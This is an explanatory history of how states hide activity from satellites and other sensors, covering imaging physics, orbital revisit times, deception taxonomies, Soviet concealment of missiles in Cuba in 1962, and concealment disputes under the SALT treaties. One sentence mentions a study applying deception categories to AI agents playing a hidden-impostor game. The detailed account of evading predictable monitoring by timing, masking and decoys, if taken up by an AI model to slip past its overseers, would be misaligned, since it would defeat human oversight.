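# How States Hide from Satellites and Sensors: Denial and Deception from Soviet Maskirovka to AI Data Centers

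## How states are watched from a distance, and how they hide

States watch one another's armies, weapons programs and factories, often from outside the country concerned, using cameras and radars on satellites, radio receivers, seismometers and other instruments. Intelligence services call this technical collection, as opposed to human intelligence, which depends on spies, defectors and informants. The states being watched respond by concealing what they are doing, disguising it, or showing the observer something misleading. American intelligence officers call these responses "denial and deception".

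The contest between watching and hiding matters most when one state has promised another not to do something and nobody can check in person. Cold War nuclear arms treaties faced this problem, and so do proposals to track the computing power used for AI, because owners may prefer not to declare their data centers. How well remote watching works depends partly on physics and partly on how much the watched side knows about how it is being watched, which can change quickly.

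### What the sensors can and cannot see

The most familiar instrument is an orbiting telescope pointed at the ground. The American KH-11, which first flew in 1976, is a reflecting telescope in a long tube that focuses an image onto a digital detector, according to Laser Focus World's *Surveillance satellites adapt to a changing world*. Earlier satellites dropped canisters of film, which took too long to reach analysts in a crisis. Optical images are easy to read because objects such as trucks are recognizable in them. But the camera needs daylight and a clear sky, and it cannot photograph anything under a roof.

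Physics also limits the detail. Light spreads slightly as it passes through any opening, so a telescope turns each point on the ground into a small blurred disc, and two points whose discs overlap too far look like one. Wright, Grego and Gronlund (2005), in *The Physics of Space Security*, give the smallest angle that a telescope can separate, in radians, as 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the mirror. Multiplying by the distance to the ground gives the smallest separation it can resolve there:

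resolution ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror diameter

The United States keeps the size of the KH-11's mirror secret. Outsiders usually assume it is 2.4 meters across, like the Hubble Space Telescope's, and Hackaday's *Watching the Watchers* (2019) uses that figure to calculate an angular resolution of about 0.05 arcseconds in green light. From an altitude of 250 kilometers, the smallest detail the telescope could resolve would be about 6 centimeters across (1.22 × 0.0000005 m × 250,000 m ÷ 2.4 m). That is enough to tell one type of vehicle from another, but not to recognize a face. This is a best case, because haze, turbulent air and a slanting view all make the picture worse. A finer detector cannot remove the blur, which arises before the light reaches it.

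Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work at night and can show that a building is in use or that an engine has run recently. But they record wavelengths of around 10 micrometers, twenty times that of green light, so the same mirror at the same altitude resolves only about 1.3 meters. Clouds also block the heat, and because many kinds of work warm a roof, a warm roof doesn't identify the activity inside.

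Radar satellites make pictures by bouncing radio waves off the target. The commercial operator Capella Space can produce sharp radar images in any weather, day or night (Wilson 2021). By the diffraction formula, a 2.4-meter antenna using 3-centimeter waves from 250 kilometers up would blur everything within nearly 4 kilometers into one spot. Radar satellites get around this limit by combining the echoes they collect along a stretch of their path, which gives them the resolution of a much longer antenna. The images show metal and hard edges well, and comparing two passes can reveal where the ground has shifted. They don't show color or painted markings, and interpreting them takes training.

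Signals interception covers radio conversations, data links, radar emissions and the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. It is the only kind of technical collection that can capture an order or a plan directly. Even when the listener cannot break the code, traffic patterns show who is talking to whom, from where and how much. Interception yields little against people who use buried cables or couriers.

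Seismometers record the waves that an underground explosion sends through rock. Analysts can work out where the explosion happened from the waves' arrival times at several stations, and roughly how large it was from the strength of the waves. Telling a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one may take another instrument, such as a sampler that collects radioactive gases downwind. Seismometers record the test but not the months of preparation before it, so they give no advance warning.

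### Why an orbit is a timetable

A satellite in low orbit cannot stay over a target the way an aircraft can, because its altitude fixes its speed and therefore the time it takes to circle the Earth. For a circular orbit, the period is 2π√(r³/GM), where r is the distance from the center of the Earth, G is the gravitational constant and M is the Earth's mass. At an altitude of 250 kilometers, the period is 89 minutes. Wright and colleagues explain that a low satellite crosses the sky in about ten minutes for someone standing under its path. The Earth turns during each orbit, so the satellite next crosses the equator about 2,500 kilometers further west. A single satellite whose orbit crosses both poles can cover the whole planet, but it sees any one place only about twice a day. The time between two chances to see the same place is called the revisit time.

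A satellite can stay over the same spot only by orbiting 36,000 kilometers above the equator. From there the 2.4-meter mirror would resolve details of about 9 meters, which is too coarse for most of what an imagery analyst wants to know. Seeing finer detail requires a low orbit, where the satellite is out of sight of any given site most of the time.

More satellites shorten the revisit time. Each is in view for about ten minutes in every ninety, so Wright and colleagues estimate that it takes nine to keep one always above a single band of the Earth. The Iridium telephone network uses 66 to cover the whole globe continuously. The company Planet reached roughly 150 imaging satellites in 2018, enough, Wilson reports, to photograph the entire Earth once a day. Small satellites carry small mirrors, however, so their images show less detail. Daily photographs also leave nearly twenty-four hours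 unrecorded between one picture and the next.

Those gaps matter more because the watched side can predict them. A satellite coasts along its orbit, so anyone can use the same equations as its owner to calculate where it will be next Tuesday. Satellites are also hard to hide because, as Wright and colleagues point out, people can see a satellite from anywhere in the area it can observe. Amateur observers track American reconnaissance satellites as a hobby, and Hackaday considers it unlikely that any technologically advanced state would be caught unawares by one overhead.

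Many imaging satellites are even more regular because they fly sun-synchronous orbits. The plane of such an orbit turns in step with the Earth's yearly motion around the Sun, so the satellite always passes a given place at about the same local time. Analysts like this because shadows fall the same way in every picture, which makes real changes stand out. It also means people on the ground know which hours of the day to worry about.

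An operator can change when a satellite passes overhead by firing its thrusters, but not often. Small changes of altitude within the same orbital plane take relatively little fuel. Turning the plane of a satellite 500 kilometers up by ten degrees requires a change in velocity of about 1.3 kilometers per second. With ordinary chemical thrusters, that burns propellant equal to more than a third of the satellite's mass, and the new orbit is as easy to observe as the old one.

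### Denial and deception

The standard American definitions distinguish denial from deception. Bruce (2020), who spent half his career at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council on the subject, defines denial in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* as activities "designed to eliminate, impair, degrade, or neutralize the effectiveness of intelligence collection". Deception means planting material in the channels that intelligence services draw on, including social media, to influence what analysts conclude or what their readers believe. The material may be false, misleading, or "true but tailored".

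Deception can rely on information that is "true but tailored." For example, a government might let a satellite photograph a real exercise in the north to keep attention away from the south.

States use different methods of denial against each kind of intelligence collection. Bruce lists encryption, landlines and couriers against signals interception; camouflage, underground facilities and work scheduled between predictable satellite passes against imagery; and counterintelligence against human sources. Wirtz observes in *Strategic Denial and Deception* that deception requires denial, since a state that spreads a false story must also stop accurate information from reaching the target, and that the story has to fit what the target already finds plausible. A state can use denial alone if it only wants to keep its rival from knowing something.

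Bruce studied eight major American intelligence failures, from Pearl Harbor to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and found that denial had contributed to all eight and deception to six. Bruce also cites a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972, more than 90 percent of which succeeded. Neither figure is a fair estimate of how often hiding works, because the eight cases were all known failures, and a list of historical deceptions leaves out both the feeble attempts that no one recorded and the good ones that no one discovered. The evidence does support the narrower point that when intelligence fails badly, the other side's denial or deception has usually contributed.

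### Six ways to hide or mislead

The most widely used classification of these methods comes from *Cheating* (1982), a book by Bell, an analyst of unconventional war, and Whaley, a historian of deception. The book divides all deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three forms of each, and illustrates them with examples from the animal world.

| | Form | What it does | Example |
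|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Masking | Blends the real thing into its background | A polar bear's coat looks white against snow |
| Hiding | Repackaging | Makes the real thing look like something else | An insect resembles a stick, which no bird wants to eat |
| Hiding | Dazzling | Confuses an observer who knows the thing is there | An octopus shoots out ink and escapes behind it |
| Showing | Mimicking | Copies features of something real to gain an advantage | A bird lays an egg that matches those in another bird's nest |
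| Showing | Inventing | Creates a false thing in its own right | An anglerfish dangles a lure shaped like a small fish, with spots for eyes |
| Showing | Decoying | Draws attention away from the real thing | A bird flutters off as if crippled, leading a predator from its nest |

The human versions apply to every sensor, not only cameras. Bell and Whaley describe a Soviet submarine that crossed the Atlantic directly beneath a merchant ship, whose noise masked the submarine's from American listening devices, at least for a while. In 1944 American planners knew that the Germans would learn from radio traffic alone that General Patton's Third Army was moving. The planners could not mask the traffic, so they dazzled the Germans by sending movement orders to five different "Third Armies", only one of which existed.

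*Demystifying Deception Technology*, a 2018 survey, calls Bell and Whaley's scheme the most frequently used classification in information security, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) applies the same six categories to AI agents that play a game with a hidden impostor. The boundaries between the categories are unclear, though. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) moves decoys to the hiding side, on the grounds that people mostly use them to conceal where the real thing is. Bell and Whaley had partly conceded this, since they hold that all showing involves some hiding. The military uses "decoy" more loosely still, for any false object meant to be detected and taken for a real one, so a rubber tank counts as a decoy even though Bell and Whaley class it as inventing.

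The broad division between hiding and showing is the useful part for a monitor because the two fail differently. Hiding leaves a gap in the evidence that an analyst may never notice, while showing adds evidence that the analyst can check with another instrument. A rubber tank may look real in a photograph, but it has no warm engine, and it returns a weak radar echo unless somebody has added reflectors. Every additional kind of sensor makes a convincing fake more expensive.

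### From signatures to proxies

Analysts seldom see what they are looking for, because a warhead may be in a bunker, a missile in a ship's hold, or a decision in someone's head. They look instead for a signature, the set of traces that an activity leaves, such as heat, vehicles, cables, fences, and the shape of a building. They study examples whose purpose they already know, note which traces recur, and search for those traces elsewhere. A trace used this way is called a proxy. *Soviet Deception and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Clark, 2021) mentions several proxies that American analysts relied on in 1962, including a standard layout for launch sites and freighters with unusually large hatches, which the Soviet Union was known to use for missiles.

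A proxy is only as reliable as a state's habit of using it at real sites and not at innocent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious site in ten is a real weapons plant, and that a certain type of double fence surrounds 80 percent of real plants and 5 percent of innocent sites. An analyst who sees the fence should raise the estimated probability of a real plant from 10 percent to 64 percent, or lower it to about 2 percent if there is no fence.

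Suppose the owner then learns that the fence gives the plants away, and removes it from most of them, so that only 10 percent still have one. A site with a fence now has an 18 percent chance of being a plant. A site without one has a 9.5 percent chance, almost the same as the analyst's starting estimate, so the fence is now of little use as a proxy. An analyst who hasn't heard about the change will still put the chance for a site without a fence at about 2 percent, less than a quarter of the true figure.

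American officials reached much the same view from experience. Bruce recalls that their 1998 intelligence estimate on denial and deception by ten states led to a strategy built around the finding that foreign governments were learning more about how the United States collects intelligence and turning that knowledge into countermeasures. A state can take down a fence in an afternoon, but other signs, such as a river diverted for cooling water, are much harder to remove.

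### Thirty looks, or none

The usual answer to a weak sensor is to look again. Let p be the chance that a single look catches the activity. The chance of missing it is then 1 − p, and the chance of missing it n times in a row, if the looks are independent, is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 and the looks are independent, the chance that all thirty miss is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so the monitor succeeds about 96 percent of the time. Under that assumption, repeated looks can make up for a poor sensor, but it doesn't follow that a satellite passing overhead for a few weeks will find almost anything.

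That result depends mostly on the assumption that the looks are independent. If nine sites in ten have a roof over the work and the tenth lies in the open, where any photograph will reveal it, the average chance of detection per look is still 0.1. But looking at a roof again reveals nothing new, so after thirty passes the monitor has still found only one site in ten.

Knowing the satellite's schedule lowers the chance of detection more than a roof does. If the people on the ground stop work and cover their equipment before every pass, p falls from 0.1 to zero for each pass. The chance of detection over thirty passes is then 1 − 1³⁰, or zero, and it would still be zero over three hundred. The monitor can detect the work only if the crew makes a mistake. If the crew hides for 27 passes but forgets three, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent.

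Stopping work whenever a satellite passes overhead loses a crew little time if there is only one satellite. Two ten-minute passes take up 1.4 percent of the day. With ten satellites whose passes don't overlap, the crew would lose three hours and twenty minutes a day, and at some point it becomes simpler to work only at night, as Indian engineers largely did at Pokhran before the 1998 nuclear tests. Darkness hides the work from optical cameras but not from radar or thermal sensors. Stopping work also hides only the activity. Deepening a shaft from 20 meters to 40 still doubles the amount of spoil, which the crew has to put somewhere.

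## Soviet maskirovka and the missiles in Cuba, to 1962

The Soviet armed forces treated hiding and misleading as one military skill, which they called maskirovka. The term covers camouflage paint, decoys, secrecy, cover stories and disinformation. Its central aim, according to Hansen's *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), is to mislead the enemy about an operation's nature, size and timing. Soviet doctrine applied it at three levels: troops hid their own vehicles and positions, armies hid where they were massing for an attack, and the high command hid the purpose of a whole campaign. In a study that Hansen cites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet Army had probably deceived its enemies on a large scale "more frequently and with more consistent success than any other army".

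The Soviet army used maskirovka on a large scale in Operation Bagration, the offensive that drove the German army out of Belarus in the summer of 1944. The Soviet command massed more than a million and a half men there, moving them at night and keeping their radios silent. Far to the south, it ordered troops to fake a buildup of eight or nine rifle divisions, supported by tanks and artillery, and it protected the dummies with real anti-aircraft guns and fighter patrols. German intelligence already expected the main blow in Ukraine, so the German army kept most of its tank divisions there. It lost about 28 divisions in Belarus within weeks.

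By 1962 the Soviet missile troops had their own writings on camouflage, and the Americans were reading some of them. That April, the CIA circulated *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops* (1962), a translation of an article from a top-secret bulletin for Soviet missile officers.

### Planning and the Arctic cover story

In the spring of 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to station nuclear missiles in Cuba in secret and reveal them in November, when they would be in place. The United States had put comparable missiles in Turkey and Italy. The main Soviet weapon, the SS-4, could reach targets about 2,000 kilometers away, including Washington.

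The General Staff gave the planning to five officers (four generals and a colonel). They used no typists. A colonel with good handwriting wrote out the proposal, and Khrushchev approved the full handwritten plan on 7 July. From May to October, nobody sent a message about the deployment by radio or wire, even in code. Officers carried everything by hand, so American listening stations had no orders to intercept.

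The planners called the operation Anadyr, after a river in the far northeast of Russia. They told the troops only that they were going somewhere cold, and told missile engineers that they would take missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. Many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. One general in Cuba asked Anatoli Gribkov, a senior General Staff officer, why his men had brought winter clothing, and Gribkov answered that tropical kit could have given away the secret.

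Other cover stories were much sloppier. Soviet specialists who knew nothing about irrigation traveled as irrigation experts, and their superiors urged them to learn the basics from the few real experts on the plane. In *Report of the Commander of the 51st Missile Division*, Statsenko (1962) complained about his own arrival in July. His party left Moscow posing as civil aviation specialists and became agricultural specialists on landing, but nobody had told the passengers about the change. They waited at Havana airport for three hours, and their hosts later moved them into buildings that local people knew belonged to the Cuban army.

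### The crossing

Trains carried the men and equipment to eight ports, four in the north and four on the Black Sea, so that activity at any one port would not reveal the operation's size. Crews loaded the missiles in darkness. They boarded up some of the equipment on deck to look like part of the ship and put metal sheets around crated weapons to defeat infrared photography. They left tractors, harvesters and ordinary trucks on the top deck for American aircraft to photograph.

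The captains didn't know their destination until they opened a sealed envelope at a set point in the Atlantic. They declared less cargo than they carried and often named Conakry, in Guinea, as their port of call. When Turkish pilots came alongside to guide the ships through the Bosporus, the crews lowered vodka and caviar to them to keep them from boarding. The soldiers spent most of the 18-to-20-day voyage below deck, under covered hatches, in heat that passed 120 degrees Fahrenheit.

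The false paperwork was itself evidence of concealment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could compare each ship's declared tonnage with its capacity, and by late August it had counted 57 voyages to Cuba in little more than a month. Blank cargo manifests had already made NSA analysts suspicious in 1961, as Clark recounts. The analysts could tell that the Soviet Union was shipping something it wanted to hide, but not whether it was anti-aircraft guns or nuclear missiles.

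### Night convoys and true reports

The missiles began to arrive in the second week of September. Hansen writes that the first landed at Mariel on 8 September, but Statsenko, who was receiving them, reported that the freighter *Omsk* brought six into Casilda on 9 September. Soviet troops had built a cinder-block wall around the unloading area at Mariel, and everyone living within a mile of the waterfront there had to leave their homes.

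Convoys carried the missiles inland between midnight and five in the morning. Statsenko's men wore Cuban uniforms and gave orders in memorized Spanish. Cuban trucks left an hour or more earlier on other roads as decoys, and Cuban soldiers staged traffic accidents and exercises. Apart from brief tests, the Soviet forces kept radio silence. Little of this could fool people living along the route, because the carriers knocked down telephone poles and mailboxes and sometimes needed a house moved to get around a tight corner.

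Many reports of missiles reached the United States, and the Soviet and Cuban services took advantage of this. According to Hansen, they passed accurate details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups and their newspapers, mostly in Miami, because the CIA did not believe those groups. Cuban intelligence also held back about 17,000 letters that mentioned the Soviet buildup, then released them to Miami in late September. The CIA ignored both the exiles' reports and the letters.

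Giving away the truth could work because analysts judge a report partly by who brings it. Exiles had for some time wrongly reported Soviet weapons in caves and underground hangars. Clark puts the number of human reports of missiles before the crisis at about 3,500. The CIA's director, John McCone, later thought six of them were accurate, or about one in 600, so an analyst who dismissed them all would have been right almost every time. A true story in an exile newspaper also made it easier to dismiss the next refugee who told it, since he might have read it there.

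A CIA rule made things worse. In May, McCone had told analysts to check reports about Cuba with the photo interpreters whenever a photograph could settle the matter, and the analysts took this to mean they could publish only what a photograph had confirmed. The postmortem by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, found that the CIA therefore kept reports of offensive weapons out of even the president's daily intelligence summary.

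The story of the deliberate leaks comes from one former Cuban intelligence officer, Domingo Amuchastegui, and Hansen warns that nobody else from that service had published an account. There were already enough bad reports before the operation to obscure the good ones, so it is hard to say how much the leaks added.

The secrecy succeeded most clearly in hiding the number of troops. The July plan called for 50,874 men, and about 41,900 were in Cuba by late October, four times as many as American intelligence estimated.

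### What showed from above

None of these measures hid a missile site from an aircraft. Sharaf Rashidov, a Soviet politician who led the first delegation to Cuba, had assured Khrushchev that the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Gribkov thought only someone with no military experience could believe that.

Statsenko's officers measured the palms and found about 50 to a hectare, with crowns three or four meters across. Four-meter crowns would cover 50 × π × 2², or about 630 of a hectare's 10,000 square meters, which matches Statsenko's figure of one-sixteenth of the ground. Three-meter crowns would cover one twenty-eighth. A launch area covered six to ten square kilometers.

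Each launcher at an SS-4 site needed a large concrete slab, and buildings, fuel trucks, tanks and hundreds of meters of thick cable surrounded the slabs. The cables were too short for crews to scatter the vehicles among any nearby trees. Rain and humidity ruled out dugouts, so the men lived in tents, which Statsenko listed among the main signs that gave the troops away. The division's camouflage nets matched the duller greens of a temperate climate and stood out against tropical leaves.

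Some of this was avoidable. Statsenko's teams had found hilly, wooded areas where slopes of 40 meters or more would have screened the launchers on all sides, but their superiors rejected the proposals twice, once because the areas weren't in the General Staff's directive and once because they lay under an international air route. The Cuban government limited each site to 400 or 500 hectares, which crowded the equipment together. The missile units also arrived last and had to build around the clock, which left no time for the camouflage they had planned.

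### One flight on 14 October

A U-2, an American spy plane that flew above 20 kilometers, found the missiles. It was sent to the right place partly because of a human source. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes a report of 7 September in which a low-ranking Cuban agent used secret writing to describe "very secret and important work" in the hills near San Cristóbal, west of Havana. Two refugees had separately described large missiles heading west from the capital. CIA officers drew a trapezoid on the map around the agent's coordinates and asked for photographs of the area.

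On 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew over the area and took 928 photographs in six minutes. Eight cans of film reached the photo interpreters just before ten the next morning, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a history by the US agency that now analyzes such images. Shortly before four that afternoon, one of the four analysts announced that there were medium-range missiles in Cuba.

American photo interpreters could work quickly because they already knew what an SS-4 site looked like, and the crews in Cuba had kept the standard Soviet layout. Corona satellites had photographed missiles inside the Soviet Union, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, had photographed the missiles' secret operating manuals. Absher, who helped draft the American estimates on Cuba in 1962, writes in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that interpreters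 used the satellite photographs and the manuals together to identify the weapons and work out when each site would be ready to fire.

In a CIA table of 29 October, analysts applied this method to each site, comparing the number of missiles, erectors, fuel trailers and generators they had seen with the number expected for a Soviet unit of that type. At the six SS-4 sites, they had seen 33 of the expected 48 missiles.

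A month later the CIA checked the total by looking at which ships could have carried the missiles. It estimated that a packaged missile was 68 feet long and that only seven of the ships on the Cuba run had hatches big enough for one. Those seven ships had made 13 voyages, and six of the voyages had almost certainly carried missiles. Assuming six missiles a voyage, the CIA calculated that the ships had delivered at least 36. The Soviet government said it had delivered 42. Statsenko's report also lists six voyages, but with an average load of seven missiles (six, eight, eight, six, seven and seven), for a total of 42.

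Things with a smaller footprint stayed hidden. Kennedy asked repeatedly where the nuclear warheads were, and the interpreters settled on a guarded facility near Mariel. *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, a Smithsonian Magazine article that draws on the raw film and interviews with former Soviet officers, reports that the interpreters were wrong. On the night of 26 October, Soviet troops moved one regiment's warheads 500 kilometers across the island to its launch area.

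### Covering the missiles afterwards

President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October. Hansen writes that when confronted with the photographs, the Soviets told the Cuban defense minister, Raúl Castro, that they would pay more attention to concealment. Soldiers then stretched tarpaulins and nets over the missiles and daubed the canvas with paint or mud. Hansen describes this as their first attempt to hide the missiles from the air.

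The Soviet crews took days to respond with camouflage. DVIDS's *Satellite Imagery Reveals Soviet Missile Buildup in Cuba* (2025) reproduces a photograph of 25 October in which canvas already covers much of the equipment. Despite the title, the photograph was taken from an aircraft. On 26 October the White House publicly complained of new efforts at camouflage, in a statement that the American ambassador to the United Nations passed to the Security Council (Stevenson (1962), in *Letter dated 26 October 1962 from the Permanent Representative*). The canvas came too late to undo the discovery, and it hid less than the crews hoped. The 25 October photograph showed tracks leading to one of the missile tents, and analysts concluded from them that a weapon inside was close to ready.

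By then American jets were flying over the sites at very low altitude, and Statsenko conceded that pictures from that height showed even the covered equipment, down to the mesh of the nets. He still maintained that the Americans had never photographed the missiles themselves. He reported to Moscow that no existing method could fully hide missile troops from modern photography, and he proposed research into invisible rays that would fog the film.

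### Soviet skill or American blindness

Hansen credits the surprise mostly to the Soviet planners. Heitchue (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, likewise calls the execution brilliant but for one fatal flaw. The historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who worked from military files that Russia declassified in 2022, are much less impressed. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* quotes their verdict of "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" and adds evidence from the same files, such as generators and fuses that failed because nobody had prepared them for a tropical climate.

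Holland blames Washington for the delay. Until September, a U-2 had flown the length of Cuba about twice a month. On 29 August one photographed SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles there, the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the next day, and on 9 September Taiwan lost one over China. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that a loss over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad. The officials agreed to replace one long flight with four safer ones, two that stayed off the coast and two that crossed small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also canceled flights when forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky, so the last of the four did not take place until 7 October.

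Recognizable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area by 17 or 18 September. None of the four flights covered western Cuba, so none could have found it. When Heyser flew over the area, nobody had photographed it for 45 days. The restrictions may have delayed the discovery by almost four weeks, though September storms would have caused some of that delay anyway. Statsenko's first regiment became ready for combat on 20 October, soon after Heyser's flight.

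The Soviets contributed to the gap, apparently by accident, because their SA-2 missiles discouraged American reconnaissance flights without being fired. McCone believed the SA-2s were there to block reconnaissance, but Holland notes that the Soviet plan meant them only to protect the ballistic missiles from air attack. Statsenko thought his superiors should have closed the sky to American aircraft altogether. He complained that they kept the air defense radars switched off until 26 October, although the crews had been ready since 1 October.

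American analysts' own assumptions also helped the deception. A special estimate of 19 September concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, because it had never placed them outside its own bloc and would not risk the American reaction. Soviet diplomats were promising Kennedy that it would not do so, but the estimate rested mainly on precedent, so the Soviets only had to avoid disturbing what analysts already believed. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, defended it by saying that no method could predict when an enemy was "about to make a dramatically wrong decision".

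The advisory board, under James Killian, called the affair a "near-total intelligence surprise" in its report of 4 February 1963. It listed 35 examples of warning signs available between May and October, and blamed the agencies for failing to put them together, to warn senior officials or to revise the September estimate. The board knew that Rusk had broken up the long flight, yet it faulted the agencies for not requesting more flights. Holland counters that CIA planners had stopped asking because officials had made it clear they would refuse.

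Hansen points out that the ten-page report never mentions denial or deception, which American intelligence did not study systematically until about twenty years later. He thinks analysts trained to expect deception could have uncovered the operation long before the October flight. They might well have taken the ships and the agent's report more seriously and pressed harder for photographs. But McCone had been warning of missiles since August without such training, and he could not prove he was right until a plane flew over San Cristóbal.

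## Arms treaties that banned deliberate concealment, 1972 to 1991

The United States flew U-2s over Cuba but could not fly them over the Soviet Union. It had stopped its Soviet flights in May 1960, after a Soviet missile shot down one of the planes, and that August it began photographing the country from space. The first successful Corona satellite brought back more imagery of the Soviet Union in one day than the U-2s had in four years, as Richelson (2007) recounts in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*. Soviet officials called satellite photography espionage. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy feared that admitting to the satellites would push Soviet leaders to interfere with them, and the American government did not officially acknowledge the satellites until 1978.

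Arms control gave the American and Soviet governments a reason not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each wanted limits on the other's nuclear missiles, but the Soviet government would not accept foreign inspectors, so each side had to check compliance from outside the other's territory.

On 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defenses against such missiles. Both agreements committed each side, in almost the same words, to check compliance by "national technical means of verification", not to interfere with the other side's means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

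The promises were narrower than they sound. Neither agreement defines national technical means or mentions satellites. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a secret study for the US arms control agency, took the phrase to mean reconnaissance satellites and a few large ground radars, and took "technical" to exclude spies. The ban on concealment also exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could keep doing so. The ban protected only the verification of these two agreements. Harris, in *Breakout*, a companion study, concluded that a state had almost no legal duty to leave anything else uncovered. Harris also warned that both texts tied national technical means to "generally recognized principles of international law", so the Soviet government could argue that a satellite gathering other intelligence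 was spying and had no protection.

### Counting what shows from above

Analysts cannot use satellites to count missiles kept in sheds and factories, but they can count silos, which take a long time to dig and cannot move. Around 1966, American planners stopped trying to limit missiles themselves and turned to limiting launchers as a proxy, because satellites could monitor launchers more easily. Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA missile analyst who served as American commissioner on the body that handled complaints, described this choice in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979).

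The Soviet Union soon showed how such a proxy can fail. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators never agreed on what "heavy" meant. They relied partly on silo size, which neither side could increase by more than 10 to 15 percent. Soviet engineers fitted a much larger missile, the SS-19, into slightly enlarged silos built for the SS-11. The United States conceded that this broke no rule, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings* (1979) on SALT II monitoring described it as getting around the safeguard American negotiators thought they had won.

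The wording was also loose. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent wider adds 32 percent to its volume (1.15² = 1.32), while making it 15 percent deeper as well adds 52 percent in total (1.15³ = 1.52). The SALT II Treaty (1979) capped the increase in volume at 32 percent, whether the silo was made wider, deeper or both, and defined heavy missiles by weight.

SALT II also covered missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads sat under a nose cone, so the negotiators counted by type. Once a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, and every launcher of a type built to fire it counted as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles. Bombers needed visible differences that showed what they could do. The Soviet Union, for example, promised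 to alter 31 Myasishchev bombers it used as tankers so that satellites could see they could no longer bomb. Under these rules, if a side left a weapon's purpose unclear, the weapon was counted as the most dangerous thing it could be.

The counts were good but not perfect. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to report that it had gone six submarine launchers over a threshold that required it to start scrapping old silos. The Soviet side reported 23, which the CIA checked and found correct. By early 1976, the Soviet Union had missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old silos, and it admitted this before the Americans could complain. CIA analysts followed the work closely. In the *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction of Older ICBM Launchers*, they judged that of 67 launchers due for dismantling by October 1976, at least 39 were finished and another 20 were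 nearly finished, apart from equipment still lying around the sites.

### Covers, nets and shelters

American negotiators expected problems with submarines because satellites can count their launchers only while the vessels are in view. Six days before the 1972 signing, they told the Soviet delegation that the ban on concealment was particularly important for submarines at berths or being fitted out. This statement was unilateral, and Graybeal later warned senators that such statements were not binding.

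Soviet concealment grew anyway. Perry found that it increased after 1968, when preparations for the talks were under way, and spread further after 1972. He thought this suggested that the Soviets had come to understand what American satellites could see. A State Department report, printed with Graybeal's testimony, describes a substantial increase in concealment around long-range weapons programs in 1974. The concealment did not prevent the United States from checking compliance with the agreements, but officials worried about the trend.

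The United States complained about the concealment in early 1975 at a special session of the Standing Consultative Commission, the private forum that the ABM Treaty had set up for such questions. A briefing paper for President Ford, the White House's *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1975), shows that concealment was one of four American complaints. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later credited American pressure with halting the growth in concealment. It may be right, but the State Department dates both the complaint and the end of the growth to early 1975, so concealment may already have been leveling off.

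Two later disputes concerned missile silos. In early 1977, American analysts saw a large net over a test silo that Soviet crews were converting. The Soviet side denied that the agreement applied, then took the net down. The Soviet side also complained about shelters that the US Air Force put over Minuteman silos to keep the weather off during construction. Until 1972 these had covered at most 700 square feet, but in 1973 the Air Force began using shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any one time, each for up to four weeks. Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate Soviet complaint. The Air Force cut the shelters' size by about half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979, and SALT II then banned any silo shelter that impeded verification.

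By complaining, the United States revealed what it had seen. In 1973 and 1974, American monitors noticed that a Soviet air defense radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles, which could have been a step toward a forbidden missile defense. The United States raised the issue, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union may have been correcting a breach, but it had also learned that the Americans could detect such tests. Graybeal warned that the Soviets must not be able to use the commission to collect intelligence.

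### Encrypted telemetry

The conflict between complaining and keeping secrets was sharpest over telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust and the acceleration it produces can calculate the mass it is pushing. Telemetry helped the United States check compliance with limits that photographs could not verify. SALT II, for instance, allowed each side one new type of light missile, and counted an existing missile as a new type if its weight changed by more than 5 percent.

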